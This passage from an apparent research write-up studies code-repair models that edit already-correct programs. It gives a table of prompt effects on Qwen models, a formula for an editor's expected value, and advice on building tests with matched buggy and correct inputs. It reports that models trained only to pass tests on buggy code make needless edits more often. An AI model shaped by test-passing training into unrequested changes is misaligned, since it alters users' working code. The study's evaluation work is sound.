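Changing the instruction is the easiest remedy, and it worked well in FixedBench when the prompt told agents to change nothing and report that the bug was absent if they couldn't find it. Zhan and colleagues tried a similar prompt on their correct programs, telling the model to check for bugs first and return the code exactly as given if there were none. Their prompt also labelled the program "Code" instead of "Buggy code", so the permission to do nothing may not explain the whole effect.

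| Model | Left unchanged, standard prompt | Left unchanged, new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 30.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained to pass tests | 19.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, PreciseCoder | 48.0% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 31.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained to pass tests | 26.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PreciseCoder | 45.8% | 80.4% |

The prompt helped every model, but it didn't remove the effect of training. Even when told it could leave the code unchanged, the 4B model trained only to pass tests on buggy programs edited correct code much more often than the untrained model did with the same prompt. Its tendency to edit therefore can't come only from following a prompt that says there is a bug.

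Instructions also add to the effect of training. With the new prompt, the 4B model that had trained on some correct programs left about 83% of the test programs unchanged, up from 73.7%.

Zhan and colleagues report the new prompt's effect only on correct programs, so we can't tell from their results whether it also made models overlook real bugs. FixedBench suggests that the prompt could, since the agents tested there left faulty fixes in place even more often than correct ones.

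### Why a test needs both kinds of input

The average value of an editor is

(share flawed) · (repair rate) · G − (share sound) · (needless-edit rate) · H.

A test with only flawed inputs measures the repair rate, and one with only sound inputs measures the needless-edit rate, so relying on either alone can lead to choosing the wrong model. Qwen3.5-4B repairs buggy programs 4.5 points less often when its training includes correct code, but it also makes needless edits to correct programs 54 points less often. If a repair scores 1 and a needless edit scores −3, the version trained on correct code is the better choice unless more than 97% of inputs are flawed.

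Neither version would be worth using if only one input in ten were flawed. With those penalties, the better one would score about −66 per 100 programs, compared with 0 for doing nothing. To break even at its current repair rate, it would have to leave about 98% of correct programs unchanged. A developer could lower that required percentage by having users approve each edit, which makes a needless edit less harmful.

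The flawed and sound inputs in a test should also be as alike as possible. If the flawed sentences came from learners and the sound ones from newspapers, a model could score well by leaving alone anything that sounded like a newspaper. The buggy and correct programs in Zhan's tests came from different programming problems, so the tests don't fully rule out this shortcut. A stricter test would use each program twice under the same prompt, once with a planted bug and once without. It would also include half-finished repairs, because a good fix is harder to tell from a bad one than a clean program is from an obviously buggy one.
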